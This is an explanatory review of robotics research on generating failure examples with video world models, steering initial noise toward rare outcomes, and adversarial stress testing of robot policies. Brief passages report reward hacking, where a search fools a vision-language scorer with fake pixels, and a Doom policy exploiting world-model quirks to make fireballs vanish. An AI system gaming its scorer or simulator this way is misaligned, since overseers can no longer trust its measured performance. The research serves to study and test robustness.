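The software creates the new path by applying the donor's movements in order, starting from the host's pose. If the donor's gripper moved down 3 cm and opened, the host's gripper does the same from its own starting point. The software can also offset the path to change where the failure happens.

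The world model receives the host's first image, the combined movement and a neutral description of the task, and generates 3.2 seconds of video. Because the description does not mention a failure, any failure in the video must come from the movement or a model error.

### Labeling the result afterwards

The same movement can have a different outcome in a new scene. In the donor recording, a gripper that opens early may drop the reel on the table. If the host's gripper is already above the stack, the reel may land where it belongs, and the donor's label would be wrong. Santhosh and colleagues therefore use the same VLM agents as before to label each generated video by what it shows, and have people check the videos.

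They paired 27 donors with two hosts each and generated every pair twice with different random noise, for 108 candidates. They kept 75 clips for training, of which 69 show the donor's kind of failure and six show another kind. Some of the other 33 were realistic but showed successes, so they couldn't be used as examples of failure. Across all their experiments with this task, they discarded 9.8% of the videos as unusable.

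Dream2Fix, in contrast, labels each clip with a failure type and a correction based on the perturbation. Its VLM verifier checks that the clip shows a failure, but if a shifted gripper knocks over the pot instead of missing the lid, the labeled correction is still to move the gripper back.

### What the new clips added to a failure detector

Santhosh and colleagues used their clips to train a failure detector that bases each decision on seven frames covering 1.2 seconds. They tested it on 74 real recordings from a separate session. Of these, 41 contained no failures and the other 33 contained 36 failures in total.

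| Training data | Failures detected, of 36 | Average precision | Clean recordings with a false alarm, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 25 | 0.04 | 41 |
| Real recordings, one ordinary moment per failure moment | 21 | 0.31 | 4 |
| Real recordings, five ordinary moments per failure moment | 28 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Real recordings and 75 generated clips | 33 | 0.51 | 0 |

Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector gives moments of failure higher scores than ordinary moments. The detector trained with generated clips did best on all three measures. It caught all 12 slips and all 10 handover drops, and missed 3 of the 14 failed pickups.

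The generated clips increased the number of failure moments in the training data from 105 to 233. The detector trained with them detected five more failures than the better of the two detectors trained only on real recordings. But those two detectors differed by seven failures, although they learned from the same 66 recordings, so the result is clearly sensitive to how the team sets up the training. With only 36 failures, some of the gain could also be chance.

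The drop from five false alarms to none would matter in a factory, where workers may start to ignore an alarm that often goes off for no reason. The team scored all the detectors on the same final test labels, but it had corrected some of those labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, which could make the detectors look better than they are. It would also help to compare the generated clips with simpler ways of getting more examples, such as changing the colors in videos of real failures.

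Santhosh and colleagues' second study uses recordings of deliberately provoked failures from *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. They picked three of the tasks after an initial screening and trained a smaller and a larger VLM to classify each recording as a success or a failure. The table shows the share of real failures that each VLM recognized before and after adding generated clips to its training data.

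| Task | Smaller VLM | Larger VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object into a black box | 93.3% → 100% | 98.3% → 100% |
| Put a vial and a test tube into a rack | 53.3% → 53.3% | 43.3% → 48.3% |
| Put a can into a drawer | 82.5% → 96.7% | 94.2% → 96.7% |

Accuracy across successes and failures combined followed the same pattern. On the drawer task, it rose from 84.4% to 97.0% with the smaller VLM and from 94.8% to 97.0% with the larger one.

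The rack task remained difficult, with a final accuracy of 58.5% for the smaller VLM and 54.1% for the larger one. One possible reason is that a vial can miss its slot by a few millimeters, which is hard to see in a real video and hard to generate correctly. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about eight failures for every success, where always answering "failure" would be right about 89% of the time. Because of the screening, the results may not carry over to the other tasks in the dataset.

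### Errors that the checks can miss

Both projects use VLMs to examine their clips, and VLMs are not very good at noticing brief physical errors. For *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had people label such errors in 761 generated robot videos. Of the videos from Cosmos3-Nano, 20% showed an object moving before the robot touched it, 11% showed an object passing through a solid surface, and 74% showed a rigid part of the robot bending or stretching. FailureGen's videos may have fewer errors because Santhosh and colleagues first adapt the model to their robot.

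Yang and colleagues then gave Gemini 4 Argon 16 evenly spaced frames from each video. It was weakest at detecting objects that pass through surfaces, where it gave a faulty video a higher fault score than a sound one 78% of the time. When geometry software selected the frames in which objects might overlap, the same VLM did so 89% of the time.

Dream2Fix's inverse dynamics check estimates the gripper's movement, so it can pass a clip in which the arm moves correctly but the lid jumps into the gripper by itself. It may also reject good clips. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model on videos from physics simulators, in which the arm had certainly followed its commands. The model's error was 5.6 times as high for movements borrowed from another task as for expert movements. A filter that has learned only from successes may therefore favor failures that resemble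 successes.

Co and colleagues also tested a perturbation very close to one of Dream2Fix's. They replayed a movement with the gripper held open, so the object should have stayed where it was. Ctrl-World passed this test in 56% of cases and Cosmos3-Nano in 23%, averaged over three simulators. When a model fails, the object typically moves as if the gripper had closed on it. If the clip ends with the robot completing its task, the VLM verifier should discard it, which wastes only computing time. A clip in which the open gripper lifts the lid and then drops it is more of a problem, because it does show a failure and the verifier may keep it.

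Other projects use stronger checks on generated demonstrations. *RoboCurate* (2026) estimates the robot's actions from a generated video, replays them in a physics simulator and keeps the video only if the two match. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) uses a similar replay to check whether the actions complete the task. Replaying can expose a gripper that seems to touch an object in the image but is actually in front of it. However, the simulator needs a 3D copy of the scene, which reduces the advantage of generating video. *VeriTouch* (2026) generates touch readings along with the video, so a verifier can check for contact directly, although the readings are also predictions. Xu and colleagues execute perturbed actions to see what actually happens, then use the results to repair a world model.

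### Which failures each method can reach

Dream2Fix perturbs recorded successes, so it can use any large collection of them and needs no recorded failures. But it produces only four types of failure, which Li and colleagues chose because current world models can reproduce them reliably. These do not include tilting the gripper, lowering it too far or sending it to the wrong object.

FailureGen can reuse a mistake that would be hard to write as a simple perturbation, such as two arms letting go at the wrong moment during a handover. Someone must have recorded the mistake first. In the industrial test, all 75 clips come from 23 recorded failures.

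In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a vision-language-action model attempt 85 simulated tasks and collected 85,969 failed runs. They identified 36 types of failure, including ignored instructions, skipped steps and poor coordination between the arms. Perturbing the moment when the gripper closes would produce few of these. But a small set of perturbations can lead to many outcomes. In an example from *FailSafe*, a slightly misplaced grasp can cause an object to slip while the robot carries it.

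Neither method is well suited to discovering unfamiliar kinds of accident, because Dream2Fix starts from an engineer's list of mistakes and FailureGen from a collection of recorded ones. Both can show a known mistake leading to a new outcome, as in the six FailureGen clips whose failure differed from the donor's. But the world model has to predict that outcome. Guo and colleagues say that Ctrl-World's training data lacks many kinds of failure, and that the model is imprecise about collisions and sliding objects.

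Co and colleagues found a similar limit when they replayed movements from one task in the scene of another. The six world models they tested reproduced a movement less accurately the more it differed from what was usual in the new scene. FailureGen therefore has a good reason to match donors and hosts at the same step of a task, but matching also keeps the new failures close to the old ones. According to *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), generating failures without recorded failures to learn from is an open problem.

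Dream2Fix's verifiers narrow the range further by discarding clips in which the arm moves too fast. This makes sense for teaching corrections, but the remaining clips cannot show an arm swinging wildly toward a person. The labels in both projects also describe failures without recording how dangerous they are, so dropping a knife would get the same label as dropping a sponge.

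## Steering a world model toward rare outcomes

Dream2Fix and FailureGen produce failures by changing the robot's movement, but a robot can also fail while repeating a movement that succeeded before. In one StressDream task, a robot arm puts an open bag of coffee beans into a container, and the cameras can't fully show how many beans are in the bag. A movement that works with a half-empty bag may spill beans from a full one.

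The thesis *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (Seo, 2026) uses the term aleatoric uncertainty for cases where randomness allows several outcomes to follow the same action. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. StressDream addresses aleatoric uncertainty by keeping the scene and the movement fixed and searching for initial noise that makes the world model show a bad outcome.

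### How many random videos it takes

Suppose that 1% of the videos a world model generates for a given movement show a spill. The chance of seeing at least one spill in 10 independent videos is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Reaching 95% takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 300 videos. At three minutes per video, that is 15 hours for a single movement. At that rate, checking the 240 demonstrations in StressDream's policy experiment would take about 150 days. Even then, a spill that occurs in 0.5% of videos would have a 22% chance of not appearing in any of the 300.

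In its robot tests, StressDream generates 10 videos per search and uses each one to choose the noise for the next.

### Choosing the movement with the least bad outcome

With the observation history h and the actions a fixed, choosing the initial noise ε means choosing the video. Seo and colleagues define the best movement as:

a* = argminₐ max_ε C( f(ε, h, a) )

Here f is the world model, and C is a score that is higher when the video shows a failure. The inner search (max) looks for the noise that gives the worst video for a given movement. The outer search (argmin) picks the movement whose worst video has the lowest score. Suppose the worst video scores 2 when the arm drops the bag from a height and −3 when it lowers the bag first. The arm should then lower the bag first, even if most drops end well.

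This rule is very cautious because it treats a movement that spills once in 10,000 attempts like one that spills half the time, as long as the search finds both spills. The search also needs a limit on how unusual the noise can be, because unusual enough noise might make the model show beans passing through a sealed bag. The score C therefore has one part for whether the failure happens and another for whether the noise still resembles ordinary random noise.

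### Turning a yes-or-no answer into a score

For the robot tasks, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B receives the generated video from all three cameras and a question such as "Is the coffee bean spilled?" The score compares the probabilities of its two possible answers:

failure score = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.8, the score is −1.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 2.2. For questions like "Are the two blocks stacked?", "no" indicates failure, so the score has to increase with the probability of "no" instead.

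The probabilities can show that one video is slightly closer to a spill than another, while a plain "no" would not help the search much because most early videos would get that same answer. The software can also use the probabilities to calculate a gradient, which measures how a tiny change to each number in the video would change the score.

### Ten small steps

The search starts from random noise. In each round, the software generates a video, scores it and changes the noise in the direction that should raise the score:

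εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + η × ∇C

∇C is the gradient, and η sets the step size. After 10 rounds, the software keeps the video with the highest failure score.

The VLM's gradient describes changes to the video, but the search has to change the noise. An exact conversion would trace the effect of each noise value through all 50 denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Seo and colleagues use a shortcut:

gradient for the noise ≈ β × gradient for the video

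The factor β is a constant. The shortcut is possible because the noise and the compressed video are arrays of the same shape, with 57,600 numbers each. It assumes that raising a number in the noise mainly raises the number in the same place in the compressed video. This is a big simplification, based on an earlier observation that diffusion models behave roughly this way.

In tests on Ctrl-World, the shortcut raised the VLM's score but the exact calculation did not. One suspected cause of the exact calculation's failure is numerical error building up over the 50 steps. This result is a good practical reason to use the shortcut, but it doesn't show how closely the shortcut approximates the true gradient.

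The search stays close to the starting noise. The software limits each gradient to a length of 1 and uses a step size of 1, so 10 rounds move the noise at most about 10, while two independent random noise vectors are typically about 340 apart. Seo and colleagues therefore describe the method as a local refinement and suggest combining it with a broader random search. If steering finds no spill, there may still be one elsewhere in the model's distribution.

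### Why the most probable noise is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is the more probable result of every flip. But that sequence would almost certainly never come up, because vastly more sequences have about 600 heads. Those sequences belong to the typical set, which contains nearly all random draws.

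The initial noise behaves in a similar way. Each of its 57,600 numbers comes from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each number's most probable value is 0, so the all-zeros vector has the highest probability density. But a random vector is almost never near all zeros, because the squares of its numbers average about 1, which makes its length close to √57,600, or 240. The standard deviation of this length is only about 0.7, so nearly all random vectors have lengths between 238 and 242.

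The world model learned to remove noise of this kind, and it may generate nonsense from a noise vector with a length of 200. A rule that favored more probable noise would make the problem worse by pulling the vector toward zero. StressDream instead uses three terms that penalize departures from a typical draw.

One term checks the length of the vector, where D is the number of values in it:

−( ‖ε‖ − √D )²

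A vector can have the right length but consist of a few huge numbers and thousands of zeros. The isotropy term detects this kind of pattern. The software shuffles the numbers, cuts them into m blocks of k numbers each, and calculates how the positions in the blocks vary:

Σ̂ = (1/m) × Σᵢ εᵢ εᵢᵀ  
isotropy term = −(1/k) × ‖Σ̂ − I‖²

In the first line, εᵢ is one block. The matrix I stands for the ideal case, where every position has variance 1 and no two positions are correlated. The software averages the result over 1,000 shuffles.

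Shuffling destroys spatial patterns, so the isotropy term can't detect smooth blotches or fine stripes in the noise. The remaining term looks for these with a Fourier transform, which splits the noise into coarse and fine patterns. It groups them into B frequency bands and compares the average power p in each band b with the mean over all bands, p̄:

−(1/B) × Σ_b ( p_b − p̄ )²

Random noise has about the same power in every band. The team weights the three terms by hand for each world model. The software also rescales the noise to its typical length if the length drifts from that value by more than 3.

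### A toy car with known physics

Because nobody can list every possible outcome for a real bag of beans, Seo and colleagues built a simulated car to check whether steering finds only failures that are possible. The car drives at constant speed and sometimes turns left when it should turn right, or the reverse. A run fails if the car enters a circle in the middle of the map.

One experiment simulated 5,000 combinations of starting position and steering commands, running each 10,000 times. A combination was labeled as able to fail if the car entered the circle in any run. By this test, 2,147 combinations could fail and 2,853 apparently could not. A small world model, trained on 4,000 other runs, then used the first image and the commands to classify each combination.

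Steering detected 89% of the combinations that could fail and correctly identified 93% of the others as safe. Sampling 10 random futures missed many possible failures, because the car may reach the circle only if it turns the wrong way at several specific moments.

Without the three plausibility terms, steering raised many more false alarms and predicted worse outcomes than the car's physics allowed. The team also measured how far the generated images were from the training data, with higher scores meaning less familiar images:

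| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 167 |
| Steering with all three terms | 172 |
| Steering without the frequency term | 172 |
| Steering without the isotropy term | 187 |
| Guidance during denoising | 195 |
| Steering without the length term | 206 |
| Steering without any of the terms | 697 |

The length term made the largest difference of the three, and removing only the frequency term barely changed the score. The frequency term may matter more for larger videos, but this test gives little reason to include it.

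The result is strong evidence that changing the noise can reveal possible failures without producing many impossible ones. However, the toy version used exact gradients, noise with only 1,024 numbers, and a learned measure of the car's distance from the circle. It did not test the VLM or the gradient shortcut.

### Finding failures on a real robot's tasks

The robot experiments covered six tasks and used Ctrl-World as the world model. Seo and colleagues first adapted it with recordings of each task, including failures, because the released version predicted their scenes less accurately.

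| Task | What counts as a failure | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a block on another | The block is not on top, or falls off | 250 |
| Put a knife in a light plastic bowl | The knife falls out or the bowl tips over | 170 |
| Take a knife from under a spoon | The knife stays on the plate or the spoon falls off | 200 |
| Pour coffee beans into a bowl | Beans land on the table | 100 |
| Put an open coffee bag in a container | Beans leave the bag | 170 |
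| Put an open bag of gummy bears in a container | Candy leaves the bag | 150 |

The test used 100 movements that had ended in failure on the robot. The world model generated video from the first images and the movement, and people judged whether the video showed a failure. The baseline generated the same number of videos from random noise and kept the one with the highest failure score.

Recall, the share of real failures that appeared in the generated videos, rose from 54% with random generation to 94% with steering. With 100 movements, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, recall does not measure false alarms.

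Steering also produced failures for some movements that had succeeded on the robot. Seo and colleagues argue that these are not necessarily false alarms, because the robot may have succeeded by luck and many of the movements looked risky. This is plausible, and steering produced no failures for other successful movements. A more convincing check would be to repeat each successful movement on the robot, say 20 times, and see whether the ones that failed under steering fail more often than the others.

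The test also does not measure how well steering finds events with a 1% chance of happening on a robot, because all 100 movements had actually failed, and many of those failures may have been likely from the start.

### Giving risky demonstrations less weight

The team then used steering to improve π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They collected 40 successful demonstrations for each task and, for each one, steered the world model toward failure. They gave a weight of 1 to demonstrations that still succeeded in the steered video and 0.1 to those that failed.

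The weights affected both how often training used a demonstration and how much the policy learned from it each time, so a risky demonstration would have had roughly a hundredth of the influence of a safe one. For comparison, the team trained another copy of π0.5 on the same demonstrations, weighted equally.

Each policy attempted each of the six tasks 20 times on the robot. The average success rate was 39% with equal weights and 71% with the weights from steering, or about 47 and 85 successes in 120 attempts each. The policy trained with the weights from steering did better on every task. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 attempts are too few to measure the gain on any one task precisely.

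The improvement is impressive because both policies had the same number of robot demonstrations. It is less clear how much of the improvement required steering. The team could have given low weights to demonstrations that failed in unsteered videos, or asked a person to mark the risky ones. A simple rule, such as preferring demonstrations that release the bag close to the table, might also help. Without comparisons with these alternatives, the experiment supports the whole procedure but doesn't isolate the benefit of searching the noise.

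Both policies also trained and ran on the same six tasks, so the result is evidence that the robot learned more reliable ways to do those tasks. It doesn't show that the robot can handle unfamiliar dangers.

### Would a closed bag spill?

Steering would be useless for comparing movements if it could make any bag spill. In one set of examples, steering toward a spill made beans fall out of an open coffee bag but not a closed one, and it did not make sticky candy fall out of an open bag.

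These examples support the claim that steering is consistent with what the model has learned about objects. But they cover only a few scenes, and a search that moves such a short distance could also miss a spill that is possible under the model. The search succeeded with the open coffee bag, so this explanation is less likely for the closed one. The candy result is harder to interpret because the team's task list includes candy spills as a possible failure.

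The same property can hide real dangers. In the team's driving tests, a world model that had not trained on collisions could not produce one even with steering. In one video the other vehicle disappeared, so typical noise does not guarantee a physically realistic video.

A bag that looks closed might burst when it lands. If the world model has never learned that bags burst, steering will make the drop look safer than it is.

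### Prompts, false scores and computing time

Like an edited scene, a StressDream search starts from a written description, and the wording affects which failures the search targets. In the task with the knife under the spoon, the VLM is asked whether the spoon is on the plate. The robot also fails if it leaves the knife behind, but the search isn't steered toward that failure because the question doesn't mention the knife.

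The search can also raise the VLM's score without generating a spill, for example by creating a patch of pixels that the VLM mistakes for beans. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, usually called reward hacking, but found general VLMs less vulnerable to it than scoring models trained for a single task. Human judges can catch these errors in a test, but checking thousands of training clips by hand would be expensive.

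Computing time is another limit. At three minutes per generation, 10 rounds take half an hour, and each Ctrl-World clip covers only one second. Faster video models would reduce this time. For a longer movement, the software steers one clip, then continues from its last frame. It does not optimize the noise for all the clips together, so it could miss a spill that depends on how the bag shifted several seconds earlier.

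### Other ways to push a model toward failure

Instead of searching for initial noise, one can guide the video while the model is denoising it. *PhysibleMDM* (2026), which presents a method for generating physically feasible motion, notes that a half-finished sample may not contain enough information to tell whether the final one will meet the goal. Noise optimization evaluates the finished sample instead. In the toy car test, guidance during denoising produced many false alarms, although the test used a simplified version of it.

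Guidance can include its own limit on how far it pushes. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, guide a diffusion model toward runs in which a simulated robot earns little reward, then train the policy on those runs. The model generates states, actions and rewards instead of video. Their goal is to improve the average result over the worst share α of runs:

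CVaR = average return among the worst α of runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) with α = 5% is the average of the worst 5 runs out of 100. In the underlying theory, an adversary can make any run at most 1/α times as likely, or 20 times here. This limit accounts for how likely each run was, whereas StressDream's objective depends only on the worst video it finds. Foffano and colleagues report that their policies performed better under changed physics than policies from earlier methods, but they tested only on standard simulated tasks.

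Noise can also steer a robot toward success. *LoRN* (2026) does this with world-action models, which generate a video and the robot's actions together. Steering the video noise gave the highest average success rate in nine of ten combinations of model and task. This is further evidence that the noise strongly influences what happens, although in these models it can also change the robot's actions.

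Searching the noise can be slow. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), 100 steps of noise optimization improved a robot policy but took 18.9 times as long per call as two steps along directions learned in advance. A similar shortcut might help with a world model. Seo and colleagues suggest training a network to propose noise for a particular failure, but keeping that noise within the typical set remains difficult.

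Some world models generate failures without steering if the actions are bad enough. The model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) produced realistic videos of a robot stopping short of its target, even after being adapted using only successful demonstrations from one dataset. This works for mistakes in the movement itself, but steering is more useful when a reasonable movement has an unlucky result. Santhosh and colleagues suggest combining transferred movements with guided generation to cover more failures.

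One can also search for risky situations without generating video. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank situations by the risk that the current policy will fail, then collects more training data where the risk is high. The method changes the conditions, such as the terrain or a force on the robot, but does not steer the random outcome.

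Because He and colleagues know how often they select each situation, they can correct for the extra failures in their data:

weight = normal probability / probability of selection

If a situation normally occurs 1% of the time but makes up 20% of the selected data, each example gets a weight of 0.05. StressDream has no equivalent correction because its search does not record the probability of the noise it finds. An engineer can therefore learn from a steered video that a movement might cause the beans to spill, but not whether to expect a spill once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

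## Searching for the worst case with an adversary

StressDream searches for the worst outcome of a fixed movement. In adversarial scenario generation, the search also adapts to the policy. A process called the adversary picks conditions that make the policy fail, and the policy then trains on them. The adversary looks for new weaknesses in the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible under the worst condition c:

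π* = argmax_π min_{c ∈ C} R(π, c)

R is the policy's success rate, and C is the set of conditions that the adversary may choose from. Suppose two policies for moving an open bag have these success rates:

| Policy | Half-full bag | Full bag | Slippery bag | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Careful | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70% | 65% |

The fast policy has the better average, but the max-min formula selects the careful one, whose success rate on ordinary bags is 20 percentage points lower. If half-full and full bags are equally common, the fast policy succeeds more often overall unless more than 44% of all bags are slippery. The careful policy is still preferable if dropping a slippery bag could hurt someone.

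The result also depends on what C contains. If the adversary may glue the bag to the table, both policies have a worst case of 0%, so the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Much of the research on adversaries is therefore about how to limit them.

### A second agent that pushes

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) added a second policy, the adversary, whose reward is the negative of the first one's. The experiments used five simple bodies in a physics simulator, including a two-legged walker and a pole balanced on a cart. The adversary could push on certain points, such as the walker's feet, with limited force.

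The walker learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against a fixed walker, and the two keep alternating. If the adversary never changed, the walker could learn to resist only its particular pushes.

Pinto and colleagues chose forces because a heavier body or a more slippery floor affects a robot much as an extra force would. Using forces saves engineers from listing every possible difference between training and deployment. To test the idea, they changed the bodies' mass and the friction after training. For most combinations, policies trained with an adversary earned more reward than those trained without one.

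Training with an adversary also helped under unchanged conditions. Averaged over 50 training runs, it gave higher rewards on four of the five bodies, and the task for the fifth body was easy for both methods. The advantage was smaller among the best policies from each method, at about 8% for the walker and practically none for two other bodies.

The adversary learned, for example, to push the pole in the direction of travel when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. A push the other way would have been easier to counter, because the cart could slow down.

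Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always keep the policy from completing the task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the policy and disturbs it too aggressively. Domain randomization, a common alternative, draws masses, friction and other properties at random. It needs no adversary, but someone has to choose sensible ranges for these properties.

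### The most likely path to failure

A limit on force stops an adversary from winning through strength alone, but its pushes may still be very unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead search for the most probable series of events that ends in failure:

maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided the run ends in failure

Here x is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and s is the situation in which it occurs. Suppose a robot spills a bag if someone bumps the table, which has a 1% chance of happening. It also spills the bag if its grip slips and its camera freezes, and each of these faults has a 5% chance. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%, so the search should report the bump, which is more likely.

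The adversary learns from a reward with three parts. At each step it receives log p, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. It gets a bonus if the run ends in failure, and otherwise a penalty based on how far the run was from failing, which shows whether the adversary is getting closer.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system that was still in development. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These are not accident rates, because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the search was designed to cause one.

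In some failures with three aircraft, the system told all three to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already knew about this fault. Finding it again is some reassurance that the automated search works, although finding a new fault would have been better evidence.

The probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the disturbances. In some failures, a pilot who had been flying level suddenly climbed or descended toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these failures even less likely than their model implied, because the model left out the traffic warnings that pilots receive beforehand. A similar search for household robots would need estimates of how often people bump into tables.

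Lee and colleagues used the method for testing, and did not train the collision avoidance system on the failures. They also developed a version that runs a new system and an older one in parallel and looks for conditions in which only the new one fails. The same comparison could reveal situations that a robot policy handles worse after an update.

### Deforming objects until the robot fails

In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an adversary change the shape of the object a robot handles. Their search runs in Isaac Gym, a physics simulator rather than a learned world model.

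The software starts with a 3D model of an object, such as a USB plug. A vision-language model or a person selects handle points, which the search may move, and anchor points, which stay in place. When a handle point moves, the software bends the surrounding surface smoothly.

The search tries many sets of handle-point movements at once. For each deformed object, the simulator runs the unchanged policy from various starting positions and measures the policy's success rate. The software keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, copies them, moves a random subset of each copy's handle points, and tests the new shapes. Moving only some of the points preserves most of a shape that already causes failures.

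The tests covered grasping 22 household objects, opening drawers and inserting plugs. When the VLM chose the points, the success rate fell by 62% to 78% relative to the original objects, depending on the task and policy. Points chosen by people caused more failures on the drawers, where the drop reached 99%. When the researchers limited how far the handle points could move on average, the success rate still fell by 43% to 61%, so the failures do not depend on heavily distorted shapes.

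However, randomly moving the VLM's handle points reduced grasping success by 65%, compared with 76% for the search. This suggests that the grasping policy was fragile enough for random changes to expose most of the problem. The search did find serious failures sooner, which matters when every test is expensive.

Goel and colleagues then trained copies of a plug insertion policy, each on the original plug and one deformed plug. They 3D-printed both deformed plugs and ran 40 trials per shape on a real arm. The table shows the success rates.

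| | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Real robot, before | Real robot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deformed plug | 25% | 88% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Second deformed plug | 45% | 94% | 55% | 82.5% |

The real robot inserted the original plug in 90% of trials before the extra training, and in 85% and 95% afterwards. In simulation, training on the first deformed plug reduced success with the original from 96% to 87.5%, so improving on deformed plugs may have made the robot worse at inserting the original. Replacing a mustard bottle with a printed, deformed version reduced real grasping success from 80% to 30%, and doing the same with a screwdriver reduced it from 90% to 35%.

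This is strong evidence that an adversary can find real weaknesses and that training can fix them. But each copy of the policy was tested only on the original plug and the one it had trained on, so the results don't show whether it had become better at inserting plugs of other shapes. The failures are also mostly harmless, since a plug that turns in the gripper is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Cheating in a learned game

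The physical robot's results were close to the simulator's partly because Isaac Gym models rigid objects well. A learned simulator can be wrong in stranger ways, as Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found in *World Models* with a version of the video game *Doom*.

In this game, monsters shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a world model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the world model.

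In early experiments, the policy found ways to move that prevented the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the policy as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

Ha and Schmidhuber's solution was to raise the model's temperature setting, which makes its predictions more random. They trained a policy at each of several temperatures and tested each policy in 100 real games.

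| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the world model never shot. The policy trained at that temperature got nearly perfect scores in the world model but did slightly worse in the real game than random actions, which averaged 210. The policy trained at 1.15 did better in the real game than in the world model.

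Raising the temperature makes everything more random without targeting the policy's weaknesses, so it does not act as an adversary. It does make the model's errors less consistent, so a trick that works in one run may fail in the next. Scores fall, however, when there is too much randomness. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing policies in the real game, whereas a robotics team would have to run each policy on hardware.

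### Training the model against the policy

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses the learned model itself as the adversary. It trains policies from a fixed set of recordings, with no further trials. The model predicts the reward and the robot's next state, which is a list of numbers such as joint positions.

Training starts with an ordinary model that fits the recordings. After that, the policy and the model take turns. The policy learns from the recordings and from short imagined runs of two or five steps. The model then changes to minimize this loss:

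loss = λ × V − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions

V is the total reward that the policy would earn in the model, and λ is a small number such as 0.0003. The second term dominates where recordings exist and keeps the predictions accurate. In situations that the recordings don't cover, the first term makes the predictions less favorable to the policy, so the policy can't benefit from a fireball trick there.

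In theory, if the adversary can choose any model that fits the recordings well enough, and the true physics is one of them, the policy should do at least as well in reality as under the worst of these models. The practical algorithm only approximates that worst case.

On 12 standard datasets for simulated walking and running, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 773 for the best earlier method. Without the adversarial updates, it scored 694, so the updates clearly helped. However, Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies, and one of those settings had no adversary. When they chose settings without such tests, the total was 785, only slightly above the earlier method's. On maze tasks, RAMBO scored 67, while the best method without a model scored 378.

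RAMBO makes unfamiliar actions look bad whether or not they are dangerous. This can be a sensible precaution for a robot that has to learn from old recordings. But the imagined failures are not reliable examples of accidents, because RAMBO changes the model's predictions where there is no data to check them against.

### When the adversary finds errors

A policy training in a world model is rewarded for finding errors that make its task easier. *WoVR* (2026) describes a robot's grasp that succeeds in the world model but fails in reality. An adversary is instead rewarded for finding errors that make the task harder. It might find a position from which the world model predicts that beans will fall through the bottom of a sealed bag.

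Even when a world model is fairly accurate, most of the failures an adversary finds in it can be false. Suppose the adversary can choose from 1,000 conditions, of which five would make the real robot fail. The world model correctly predicts all five, but it also predicts failure for 2% of the other 995, or about 20. An adversary that found every predicted failure would return about 25 conditions, and the real robot would not fail in about 80% of them.

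The proportion of failures that are errors in the world model grows as the policy improves. Once training has fixed the five real weaknesses, every remaining failure is such an error. More training would then teach the robot to avoid things that can't happen, which could make it worse at its real task.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates this with the toy car that sometimes turns the wrong way. Driving straight past the obstacle is always safe, because there is no turn to reverse. But an adversary with too much freedom can make the world model show the car swerving into the obstacle, so a safe action appears dangerous.

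### Limits, penalties and replays

One remedy is to limit the adversary to small changes. This works well when the changes have a physical meaning, such as moving a point on a plug by a few millimeters. It is less reliable in a world model's compressed internal state, called its latent state, where a small change in the numbers can correspond to an impossible event.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who, unlike an adversary that helps to train a policy, alters the camera images a world model receives. Slight changes to the pixels can make the model predict from the wrong starting situation, so limiting how much an image changes doesn't guarantee realistic predictions.

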